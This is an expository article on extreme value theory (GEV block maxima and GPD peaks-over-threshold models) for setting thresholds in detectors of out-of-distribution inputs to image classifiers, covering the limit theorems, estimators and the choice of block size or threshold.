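# Block-Maxima and Peaks-Over-Threshold Models for Detecting Inputs a Classifier Was Not Trained On

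## Why a classifier needs a model of its most extreme scores

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes learned from labelled examples. Once in use, it will meet inputs that fit none of these classes. An input is known if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and unknown if it comes from a class or distribution absent from that data. Detectors of unknown inputs compute a score that is higher the more unfamiliar an input looks, and flag the input when its score passes a threshold. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, can turn the highest scores into probabilities. Researchers have built detectors on both of its methods for doing this, block maxima and peaks over threshold.

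### A fixed list of answers

The early layers of a neural-network classifier turn an input into a list of numbers, its features. The space of all such lists is the latent space, and detectors often work with the features from the layer just before the output. The last layer combines these features into one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into shares that add up to one. For K classes with logits f₁, …, f_K, the share of class c is

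$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}}.$$

The class with the largest share is the prediction, and people usually read the share itself as the classifier's confidence.

This formula has no option for "none of these". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that can only tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may answer confidently. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax then gives cat a share of 98%. Logits of −5 and −9 would give the same result, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Softmax confidence is therefore a relative score, as Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) put it in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. It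 ranks the known classes against each other without testing whether any of them fits the input.

A classifier can also be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the input space into patches and computes a linear function on each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost every input x, the largest softmax share of αx tends to one as the number α grows, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a patch. This happens because αx eventually enters a patch that it never leaves, where every logit is a linear function of α, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. The theorem does not apply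 directly to images, because pixel values have an upper bound. However, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had already reported a similar result for images, with a classifier of handwritten digits averaging 91% confidence on random noise.

Better features have not solved this problem. Chen and colleagues built classifiers for half of the classes in a collection of aircraft photographs and used the other half as unknown inputs. Among the unknown aircraft to which the classifier gave at least 90% confidence, the system accepted 48% as known when it used features from ResNet50, an older image network, and 87% when it used features from the stronger DINOv2. The DINOv2 system also labelled far more of the known aircraft correctly. Both systems ran at default thresholds, so part of the increase may come from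 where those thresholds fell.

### Novelty, open sets and out-of-distribution inputs

Several research communities have worked on the problem under different names. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the same classes look different, as when cartoons replace photographs. Novelty detection mainly concerns semantic shift and only has to separate known inputs from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues use the term novelty detection whether there is one known class or many, whereas *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reserves it for a single known class. Open-set recognition also requires the system to label known inputs correctly. Out-of-distribution detection, a name that dates from 2017, has the same goal in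 classification, but it also covers other tasks and lets researchers train on extra data, which open-set recognition discourages.

The two fields also usually run different tests, and this matters more for interpreting results than their different definitions do. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, for instance treating six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. Out-of-distribution researchers treat one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, such as CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Unknown inputs from a different dataset often look nothing like the training data and are easier to detect. By 2024 the two fields had become harder to tell apart. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that no open-set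 papers at the leading conferences used networks trained on images and text together. They concluded that out-of-distribution detection had absorbed open-set research, including its split-dataset tests.

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that a classifier with a reject option declines to answer when its confidence is low, to avoid mistaking one known class for another. It still assumes that every input belongs to a known class, so this differs from detecting inputs the classifier was not trained on.

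### How to score unfamiliarity

In what follows a higher score always means a more unfamiliar input, so some published scores appear here with their sign reversed.

The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax share, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It takes almost no extra computation, but like the softmax shares described above, it ignores the overall level of the logits.

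Distance to a class mean uses the latent space instead. For each known class c one computes the mean μ_c of the training features, together with a covariance matrix Σ that records how far the features spread in each direction. The score of an input with features z is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean, the version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

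$$s(z) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to distance in directions where known data vary a lot. The method assumes that each class has a Gaussian distribution, which may not hold for real features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested their network's features for normality, and every class failed the test.

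Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. They rescale each feature list to length one and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest training point, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the output of a network that has learned to compress and rebuild known inputs. The network should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so this error can serve as the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a detector of this kind alongside their baseline, and it outperformed the baseline on some tasks but not all.

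One can also estimate the probability density of the known data and call an input unfamiliar where the density is low. However, deep generative models sometimes assign abnormally high likelihood to unknown inputs, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, counts this against the whole approach. Li and colleagues show that even a perfect density can be the wrong score. Suppose known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the known data rates −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although unknown inputs are far more common at 2. A badly wrong model, with its mean far to the left, separates the two groups better because its unfamiliarity score rises with x.

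### Counting the errors

A detector can go wrong by flagging a known input or by letting an unknown one pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of known inputs that it flags. Suppose 20 known inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of 20 unknown inputs, 15 score above 20 and the remaining five score 5.5, 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 and 18.5. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other:

| Threshold | Known inputs flagged | Unknown inputs missed |
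|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| 12 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn unknown input scores higher than a randomly drawn known one, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The unknown input scores higher in 300 pairs involving the 15 high scores and in 5 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 = 65 pairs involving the other five, so AUROC is 365/400, or about 91%. Random scores would give 50%. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so squaring all the scores or applying any other increasing function doesn't change it.

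FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures one error rate with the other fixed at 5%. Its value depends on which group is called "positive". If known inputs are positive, the threshold must accept 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs also accepted, which is 25% in the example. If unknown inputs are positive, the threshold must flag 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of known inputs also flagged, which is 40% for the same scores. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, uses the first definition, as do Sun and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *In or Out?* (2023). Others use the second, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) documents papers that cite one another but switch between the two without comment. FPR95 figures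 from different papers can be compared only after checking which definition each paper uses.

Real scores can do much worse than the toy example. On CIFAR-10, with known inputs as positive and five datasets of unknown images, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 58% for softmax confidence, 38% for Mahalanobis distance and 29% for nearest neighbours. Results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis distance missed 9% of the house numbers but 84% of a set of scenes. Li and colleagues found that, across 14 networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, scores computed from the logits missed more than 60% of unknown inputs on average.

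Statistics applied to the score cannot fix some of these failures. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two groups overlapped in latent space, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54%, where chance is 50%. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), detectors that work on an already trained classifier are now highly effective on far unknowns but still weaker on near ones. A tail model, meaning a distribution fitted only to the most extreme scores of known data, does not change how the score is computed, so it cannot recover a distinction that the features have lost.

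A model of the extreme scores can also address another failure, in which a classifier's confidence scores rank inputs well but are useless as probabilities. The digit classifier that gave noise an average confidence of 91% still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because its confidence on real digits tended to be even higher.

### Where the threshold falls

Deploying a detector requires choosing a threshold, usually without examples of the inputs it should catch. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to setting the threshold separately for each test set of unknown images, since nobody can do that in deployment. Using ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the known data, they fixed one threshold that flagged 5% of known images. It missed 4% of the unknown images from one dataset, 11% from another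 and 51% from a dataset of house numbers. The false-alarm rate stayed at 5% throughout because it depends only on the scores of known images, which makes it the only error rate a designer can set in advance.

The threshold should be a score that known inputs rarely exceed, so it lies in the upper tail of their score distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting is enough to set it, because 500 of 10,000 known inputs held back from training will score above it. But at that rate, a system that handles a million known inputs a day would raise 50,000 false alarms a day. At a rate of one in a thousand, only ten of the held-back scores lie above the threshold, and an estimate based on ten events is typically off by about a third. At one in 100,000, the right threshold is probably higher than every score in the sample, so counting can't locate it.

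Fitting a familiar curve to all the scores does not solve this, because the fit depends mostly on the ordinary scores in the middle. Suppose the scores of known inputs follow an exponential distribution, and someone fits a normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation. For a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, the normal curve predicts about 3 false alarms per 100,000 known inputs, when the true number is about 670.

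Extreme value theory models the tail of a distribution without using the middle. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that, under weak conditions, the far tails of very different distributions approach the same small family of shapes, so we can fit a curve to the k largest of n observations, with k much smaller than n, and extend it beyond the data. For a given score, the curve gives the probability that a known input would score at least that high. The probability that the input is unknown also depends on how common unknown inputs are and how they score.

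There are two ways to pick the extreme scores for the fit. The block-maxima method divides the known scores into blocks of equal size, keeps only the largest score in each block, and fits the generalised extreme value distribution (GEV) to those maxima. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every score above a chosen high level and fits the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD) to the amounts by which the scores exceed that level. The level only determines which scores enter the fit, and the threshold for raising an alarm is normally higher. With 10,000 scores, 100 blocks of 100 yield 100 maxima, and a level just below the 100th largest score yields 100 exceedances. The two sets of scores differ because a block with three very high scores contributes only one maximum, and a block with no very high scores still contributes one.

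## The two limit theorems and how they are connected

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem justifies modeling block maxima with the GEV, and the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem justifies modeling exceedances with the GPD. Both theorems hold under the same condition on the scores, and a short calculation converts one model into the other.

### The largest score in a block

Let F(x) be the probability that a known input scores at most x. The largest score in a block of m independent scores is at most x only if all m are, which has probability F(x)^m. For any fixed x that some known inputs exceed, this probability shrinks to zero as m grows. With F(x) = 0.99, it is 37% for m = 100 and 0.004% for m = 1,000. To get a stable curve, one has to shift and rescale the maximum as m grows, much as the central limit theorem does with a sum.

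Fisher and Tippett first stated the theorem in 1928, and Gnedenko gave a more rigorous derivation in 1943. It concerns independent draws from a single distribution F, with M_m as the largest of the first m. Suppose that there are numbers a_m > 0 and b_m for which

$$P\left(\frac{M_m - b_m}{a_m} \le x\right) \to H(x) \quad \text{as } m \to \infty,$$

and that H is non-degenerate, meaning that it doesn't put all its probability on one value. Then H must be a GEV distribution,

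$$H(x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

for some location μ, scale σ > 0 and shape ξ. The formula applies where the square bracket is positive. For ξ = 0 one takes its limit, exp(−e^{−(x−μ)/σ}). In practice nobody needs to know a_m and b_m, because a fit to the raw maxima absorbs them into μ and σ.

Block maxima have only one family of limits because the distributions for different block sizes must be consistent with each other. The largest of 1,000 scores is also the largest of ten block maxima, each taken from 100 scores. If the distribution of maxima approaches a limiting shape, the curves for blocks of 100 and blocks of 1,000 can differ only by a shift and a stretch. This property is called max-stability, and the draft textbook *Extreme Values* (Smith and Weissman) gives the theorem that only GEV distributions have it. When blocks become r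 times as long, σ becomes σr^ξ and μ becomes μ + σ(r^ξ − 1)/ξ, while ξ stays the same (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *How long should a block be?*).

### Three kinds of tail

The GEV combines three older distributions, and the sign of ξ determines which one applies. In the table, each example is a distribution of scores, and the last two columns give the median of the largest score in a block.

| Case | Example of scores | Limit of the rescaled maximum | Largest of 100 | Largest of 10,000 |
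|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, ξ = 0 | Exponential, 1 − F(x) = e^{−x} | M_m − log m has limit exp(−e^{−x}) | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Fréchet, ξ > 0 (here 1) | Pareto, 1 − F(x) = 1/x for x > 1 | M_m/m has limit exp(−1/x), x > 0 | 145 | 14,400 |
| Reversed Weibull, ξ < 0 (here −1) | Uniform between 0 and 1 | m(M_m − 1) has limit e^x, x < 0 | 0.993 | 0.99993 |

The exponential row follows because the probability that M_m is at most x + log m is (1 − e^{−x}/m)^m, which tends to exp(−e^{−x}). Increasing the block size a hundredfold adds about 4.6 to the typical maximum of exponential scores and multiplies the typical maximum of the Pareto scores by 100. The maximum of uniform scores can only move closer to their endpoint at 1.

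Other distributions fall into the same three groups. Smith and Weissman show that Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/ν, and that a beta distribution, which takes values between 0 and 1, has ξ = −1/b, where b is its second parameter. The normal and lognormal distributions both have ξ = 0, even though lognormal data can include very large values.

Some detection scores cannot have a heavy tail (a positive ξ) because their formulas give them an upper limit. With K classes, one minus the largest softmax probability can't exceed 1 − 1/K, and the distance between two feature vectors of length 1 can't exceed 2.

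### Scores above a threshold

The second theorem grew out of work on lifetimes. De Haan (1971), in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times*, asked how the remaining life of a light bulb is distributed after it has burned for t hours, when t is large. If the lifetime is exponential, the remaining life has the same distribution at every age. De Haan proved that for lifetimes with no upper limit, the remaining life, suitably rescaled, can only approach an exponential or a Pareto-type distribution. The general theorem takes its name from two later papers, Balkema and de Haan (1974), *Residual Life Time at Great Age*, and Pickands (1975), *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*.

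Let the threshold u rise towards the largest value that F allows, whether finite or infinite. If the maxima of F have a GEV limit with shape ξ, then there is a scale σ_u > 0, depending on u, such that for high u

$$P(X - u \le y \mid X > u) \approx 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad y > 0.$$

The right-hand side is the GPD, and the approximation error vanishes as u approaches its limit. For ξ = 0 the GPD is the exponential distribution, 1 − e^{−y/σ_u}. For ξ = −1 it is uniform between 0 and σ_u, and for positive ξ its tail decays as a power of y. According to Smith and Weissman, Pickands also proved the converse, so exceedances have a GPD limit exactly when maxima have a GEV limit, with the same ξ in both.

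The GPD has its own stability property, which Belzile and Davison (2026) use for several threshold checks in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. If the excesses over u follow a GPD, then the excesses over a higher threshold v do too, with the same ξ and the scale σ_u + ξ(v − u). Scores that pass a higher threshold therefore tend to exceed it by more if the tail is heavy, and by less if the tail has an endpoint, because they are already closer to that endpoint.

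A GPD describes only the known inputs that have already passed u. To get the probability that any given known input scores above s, one multiplies by the share of known inputs above u:

$$P(X > s) \approx P(X > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{s-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

With this share included, the threshold model has three unknown numbers, as many as the GEV.

### From one model to the other

When F(x) is close to 1, −log F(x) is almost equal to 1 − F(x). At F(x) = 0.99, for instance, the two are 0.01005 and 0.01. It follows that

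$$F(x)^m = e^{m \log F(x)} \approx e^{-m(1 - F(x))}.$$

For large blocks the left-hand side is also approximately a GEV distribution. Comparing the exponents gives the tail for a single input:

$$1 - F(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}.$$

The chance that a score exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is the value of this expression at u + y divided by its value at u. The factor 1/m cancels, which leaves

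$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) \approx \left[\frac{1 + \xi(u+y-\mu)/\sigma}{1 + \xi(u-\mu)/\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi} = \left[1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma + \xi(u-\mu)}\right]^{-1/\xi}.$$

This is a GPD with the same ξ and with scale σ_u = σ + ξ(u − μ).

For a GEV with ξ = −0.2, μ = 10 and σ = 2, and a threshold of u = 12, the GPD scale is σ_u = 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. The GEV's endpoint, where the square bracket reaches zero, is μ − σ/ξ = 10 + 10 = 20, and the GPD's is u − σ_u/ξ = 12 + 8 = 20. The two also agree below the endpoint. The GEV's bracket is 0.8 at a score of 12 and 0.4 at 16, so the fraction of scores above 12 that also exceed 16 is (0.4/0.8)^5, or about 3%. The GPD gives the same fraction, (1 − 0.2 × 4/1.6)^5.

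*Indirect Statistical Inference with Guaranteed Necessity and Sufficiency* (2025) points out that when a different block size changes the GEV parameters μ and σ, the changes compensate for each other, so the GPD stays the same. If the blocks in the example become r = 32 times as long, r^ξ is 32^{−0.2} = 0.5, so σ falls from 2 to 1 and μ rises from 10 to 15. The GPD scale at u = 12 is then 1 − 0.2 × (12 − 15), which is again 1.6.

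The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose that the number of scores above u in a block follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and that the excesses are independent draws from a GPD. Smith and Weissman add up the probabilities over all possible numbers of exceedances and find that the block maximum stays below x, for x above u, with probability

$$\exp\left\{-\lambda\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_u}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

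which is a GEV distribution with its parameters written differently.

### One input or a hundred

Although the parameters match, the two distributions give probabilities of different events. Vignotto and Engelke (2020), in *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, recommend the GEV for the distribution of a maximum over many draws and the GPD for the right tail of a single variable. A detector that judges inputs one at a time needs the tail probability of a single variable.

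Suppose the scores of known inputs are exponential, so that a single known input scores above s with probability e^{−s}. For s = 9.21 this is 0.0001. The largest score among 100 known inputs exceeds 9.21 with probability 1 − 0.9999^100, which is about 1%. The GEV for blocks of 100 has ξ = 0, σ = 1 and μ = log 100 ≈ 4.61. Its cumulative probability at 9.21 is 0.99, which gives the same 1% chance of exceeding that score.

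If p is the probability for one input and q the probability for the largest of m independent inputs, then

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^m, \qquad p = 1 - (1-q)^{1/m}.$$

When mp is small, q is close to mp.

Leaving out this conversion can change a threshold substantially. Suppose a designer wants to flag 5% of known inputs, fits a GEV to the maxima of blocks of 100 exponential scores, and flags every input above the 95% point of that GEV. The threshold is then 7.58, and the detector flags only 0.05% of known inputs. The threshold that flags 5% is 3.00, so the detector misses every unknown input scoring between 3.00 and 7.58 that the lower threshold would have flagged.

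Even specialists can easily make this mistake. The review by Engelke and colleagues gives a formula for finding a single variable's quantile from a block model. It divides the tail probability by the block size, but it should multiply, because the block maximum has distribution F(x)^m. In the exponential example, with a tail probability of 0.0001, multiplying by the block size of 100 gives the 99% point of the GEV, which is about 9.21. Dividing gives 18.4, a score that about one known input in 100 million would exceed.

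### Smallest values and the two Weibull distributions

Some detectors model smallest values, such as the distance from a training point to the closest point of another class. The theory for largest values also covers these, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives. For example, negating the distances 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 gives −0.3, −0.5 and −0.9, the largest of which is −0.3. Negation also turns distances below a low threshold into values above a high one. When the score is itself a distance, such as the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, modelling its largest values requires no negation.

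Since a distance cannot be negative, a negated distance cannot exceed zero. This usually leads to a negative ξ, and Vignotto and Engelke prove that the shape is −1/p for distances measured from a point inside a cloud of p-dimensional data with a continuous density. If the endpoint is exactly zero, then for large blocks the negated minimum Z = −D_min approximately follows a reversed Weibull distribution. With α = −1/ξ and a suitable scale c,

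$$P(Z \le z) = \exp\{-(-z/c)^{\alpha}\}, \qquad z < 0.$$

Putting the minus sign back gives the distribution of the smallest distance itself,

$$P(D_{\min} \le d) = 1 - \exp\{-(d/c)^{\alpha}\}, \qquad d > 0.$$

The second formula is the ordinary Weibull distribution. Smith and Weissman write that Weibull, an engineer, derived it for the strength of materials by assuming that a system is only as strong as its weakest element. The distribution has a lower limit at zero and no upper limit, while its mirror image has an upper limit and no lower one.

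Many texts call both the ordinary and the reversed Weibull distribution "Weibull", so someone who reads that the Weibull is one of the three limits for maxima may fit the ordinary Weibull to the largest scores in a sample. The limit theorem doesn't support that choice, because the ordinary Weibull has no upper endpoint and the maxima of data drawn from it approach a Gumbel distribution. The ordinary Weibull is flexible and may still match a given set of large scores well, but the evidence for using it then has to come from the fit.

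### Conflicting signs

Authors also differ on the sign of the shape parameter. Some older work uses k = −ξ, and *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) still writes the GEV this way. Smith and Weissman describe an early analysis by the meteorologist Jenkinson of annual floods at Hartford, Connecticut, which found k = 0.26 and an absolute maximum flood of 33.2 feet. In the notation used here, ξ is −0.26, and a reader who mistook k for ξ would conclude that floods there had no upper limit.

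Other papers give ξ the wrong sign or value. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) assigns negative ξ to the Fréchet distribution and positive ξ to the Weibull, the reverse of what its own formula implies, though it later correctly associates positive ξ with heavy tails. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the SPADE detector, gives the Gumbel case as ξ = 1, although its formula has it at ξ = 0. A shape of 1 belongs to a Fréchet tail so heavy that the mean is infinite. *Introduction to Extreme Seeking Entropy*, also on novelty detection, equates a GPD with ξ = 1 to the uniform distribution, which requires ξ = −1.

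Such slips in the text need not affect the fitted models, but they make it risky to interpret a published ξ without its formula. In the formulas above, a negative ξ means that the scores have a finite upper endpoint, where the bracket reaches zero.

### Conditions and limits

Both theorems require that a limit exist, and for some distributions it does not. Clifton and colleagues overstate the case when they write that realistic data always satisfy this condition. Pickands claims only that it holds for all common continuous distributions. Smith and Weissman give a continuous counterexample whose tail probability is 1/log x, which falls so slowly that it is 10% at a score of about 22,000 and still 5% at 485 million. Discrete distributions such as the Poisson and the geometric are more relevant in practice, and their jumps are too coarse for a smooth limit. A detector whose score is a count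 could have this problem.

Even when a limit exists, real blocks and thresholds are finite, so the quality of the approximation depends on the distribution of the scores. *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak–over–threshold approach* (2018) describes two cases where the approximation is exact. If scores follow a Fréchet distribution, their maxima follow a GEV distribution at every block size, and if scores follow a Pareto distribution, their excesses follow a GPD over every threshold.

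For normally distributed scores, the error of the Gumbel approximation to the maxima shrinks only like 1/log m, and a GEV with a slightly negative shape fits far better. Smith and Weissman's formula for that shape gives about −0.18 for blocks of 100 and −0.07 for blocks of 10,000. A fitted curve can therefore have a finite endpoint even when the scores have no upper limit. Conversely, some distributions with an upper limit have maxima that approach a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint. A negative estimate of ξ is therefore weak evidence that no known input could score above the fitted endpoint. How far to trust such an estimate also depends on how many scores went into the fit.

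The basic theorems also assume independent draws. Consecutive camera frames break this assumption because high scores tend to arrive in runs. For many dependent sequences the maximum still has a GEV limit, but the maximum of m values behaves like the maximum of only θm independent ones, where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.1 in the exponential example, the largest of 100 scores exceeds 9.21 about 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, although the probability for a single input has not changed. Converting block probabilities to single-input probabilities therefore requires an estimate of θ. Exceedances over a threshold can still give the single-input probability without θ, though usually with more uncertainty than the same number of independent scores would.

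All the draws must also come from one distribution. Scores pooled at random from several classes do, because a mixture of distributions is itself a distribution. But if each block contains a single class, the maxima may come from different distributions. The same problem arises if the network gives lower scores to its training examples than to new inputs from known classes.

The two theorems describe only known inputs. Suppose that half of all unknown inputs score above 9.21 in the exponential example, compared with one known input in 10,000. If one input in 1,000 is unknown, about 83% of the inputs above that score are unknown. If only one in a million is unknown, the figure is 0.5%. The fitted tail is the same in both cases. Vignotto and Engelke raise a related objection to detectors that use distances between known classes, because those distances carry no information about where an unknown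 class will lie.

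## Fitting the tail from a limited number of scores

The limit theorems do not determine the values of two or three parameters, so a designer has to estimate them from n scores of known inputs. The fit uses only k of those scores, and Engelke and colleagues call k the effective sample size. When each class has its own tail model, k can be as low as ten.

### From scores to a threshold

For block maxima, one chooses a block size m, which gives k = n/m blocks (discarding any scores left over). Fitting a GEV to the k maxima yields μ, σ and ξ. The score that a single known input exceeds with a small probability p is then about

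$$s_p \approx \mu + \sigma\,\frac{(mp)^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi}.$$

For peaks over threshold, one chooses k and sets the level u at the (k+1)-th largest score, so choosing u and choosing k are the same decision. Fitting a GPD to the k excesses over u yields σ_u and ξ. This time

$$s_p \approx u + \sigma_u\,\frac{(np/k)^{-\xi} - 1}{\xi}.$$

When ξ = 0, the fractions become −log(mp) and −log(np/k). For 10,000 exponentially distributed scores, with m = 100, k = 100 and the true parameters, both formulas give 9.2 as the score that one known input in 10,000 exceeds.

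River levels come in natural blocks, such as years, but a set of training images has no natural order, so its blocks are arbitrary. Reshuffling the images changes the block maxima and the fitted curve, but not the exceedances. *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (Bücher and Haufs, 2025) cites two ways to make block estimates more precise: using overlapping blocks for time series, and using the maxima of all possible blocks for independent data.

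### Three estimators

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters under which the observed values have the highest probability density. For exceedances y₁, …, y_k and a GPD, it maximises

$$-k\log\sigma_u - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\xi}\right)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\left(1 + \frac{\xi y_i}{\sigma_u}\right),$$

which requires a numerical search. For both the GPD and the GEV, the estimation error is roughly normal in large samples if ξ is above −1/2. Very short tails cause trouble. When ξ is below −1, the GPD density rises to infinity at the endpoint, so moving the endpoint onto the largest exceedance makes the likelihood infinite. Software has to settle for a local maximum.

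Probability-weighted moments replace the search with averages. Let A be the average exceedance and B the average of the smaller of two exceedances, taken over all pairs. For a GPD,

$$\xi = 2 - \frac{A}{A - B}, \qquad \sigma_u = \frac{AB}{A - B}.$$

Exponential exceedances with mean 1 have A = 1 and B = 1/2, which gives ξ = 0. Exceedances spread uniformly between 0 and 1 have A = 1/2 and B = 1/3, which gives ξ = −1. The GEV version compares the averages of a single maximum, the larger of two, and the largest of three. The method needs ξ < 1, since otherwise the averages have no finite limit. *On the Block Maxima Method in Extreme Value Theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2015) reports that hydrologists like the method because it is simple and works well in small samples.

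The Hill estimator applies only to heavy tails. It averages the logarithms of the k largest scores x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₖ₎ relative to the level:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{u}.$$

The Hill estimator's standard error is about ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for a GPD fitted by maximum likelihood, so at ξ = 0.5 it is a third as large. But every term in the estimator's sum is positive, so the estimate can never indicate an endpoint. For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, where ξ is −1, the Hill estimate from the top 5% is about 0.03. Adding 10 to every score lowers the estimate to 0.002, although the shape of the tail has not changed. The Hill estimator is therefore a poor choice for detection scores with an upper limit.

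The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of k. Belzile and Davison applied many threshold-selection methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy. With GPD fits, the selected tails contained 34 to 663 totals, but the estimated 100-year rainfall varied only from 108 to 125 mm. With methods that mostly relied on the Hill estimator, the estimate ranged from 48 to 348 mm.

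### Choosing the block size and the tail size

Short blocks and low thresholds bias the fit by including ordinary scores, which the limit theorems describe poorly. Longer blocks and higher thresholds reduce this bias but leave fewer values to fit, so the estimates have higher variance.

In their paper on block length, Belzile and Davison illustrate the first problem with 921 daily wind-gust measurements from Cheeseboro in California. Treating every day as its own block led to predictions for the strongest gust in 50 years that were far above the observed record of 92 mph. Blocks longer than two days gave lower predictions that roughly agreed with one another. The paper also calculates how much precision is lost when blocks are longer than necessary. If single observations already follow a GEV exactly, replacing every 12 of them with their maximum makes the confidence interval for σ about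 eight times as wide. The interval for the 95% point grows by only 25–40%, because that point lies within the range of the maxima. Belzile and Davison therefore favour the shortest blocks that give stable results. To find them, they test whether the maxima of longer blocks have the parameters that max-stability implies from shorter ones.

The theory for exceedances requires their number k to grow with the sample size n while the share k/n shrinks towards zero. A fixed rule such as "always use the top 5%" breaks this requirement, and Belzile and Davison call such rules inappropriate. They also want at least about 20 exceedances whatever the sample size.

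Analysts usually choose k from a plot. The mean-excess plot shows, for each level v, the average amount by which the scores above v exceed it. Where a GPD fits, the points follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), which is flat for an exponential tail and falls when the tail has an endpoint. A parameter-stability plot shows the estimates of ξ from GPD fits at many levels, and the analyst looks for the lowest level above which the estimates stay constant within their margins of error. The Hill plot shows the Hill estimate for each k, and the usual advice is to take k from the first stretch where the estimate is stable.

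All three plots are hard to read because neighbouring points share most of their data, and the Hill plot can be as jagged as a random walk. Inspecting a plot for each of 1,000 classes is also impractical. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing the level and found no clear winner. Many of the automatic ones returned the lowest level they were given. In their simulations, where the true 99.9% point was known, the level that gave the closest estimate of it usually left between 10% and 13% of the data in the tail.

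### Blocks against thresholds

Bücher and Zhou (2021), in *A Horse Race between the Block Maxima Method and the Peak–over–Threshold Approach*, show that the better method depends on the distribution of the scores. Most specialists believe that exceedances make better use of the data, since a block's second-largest score may be higher than another block's maximum. But Fréchet scores fit a GEV even in blocks of one, so all n scores can enter the fit, and the error in ξ shrinks like 1/√n, which no threshold method achieves. With Pareto scores, all of which can serve as exceedances, the threshold method has this advantage instead.

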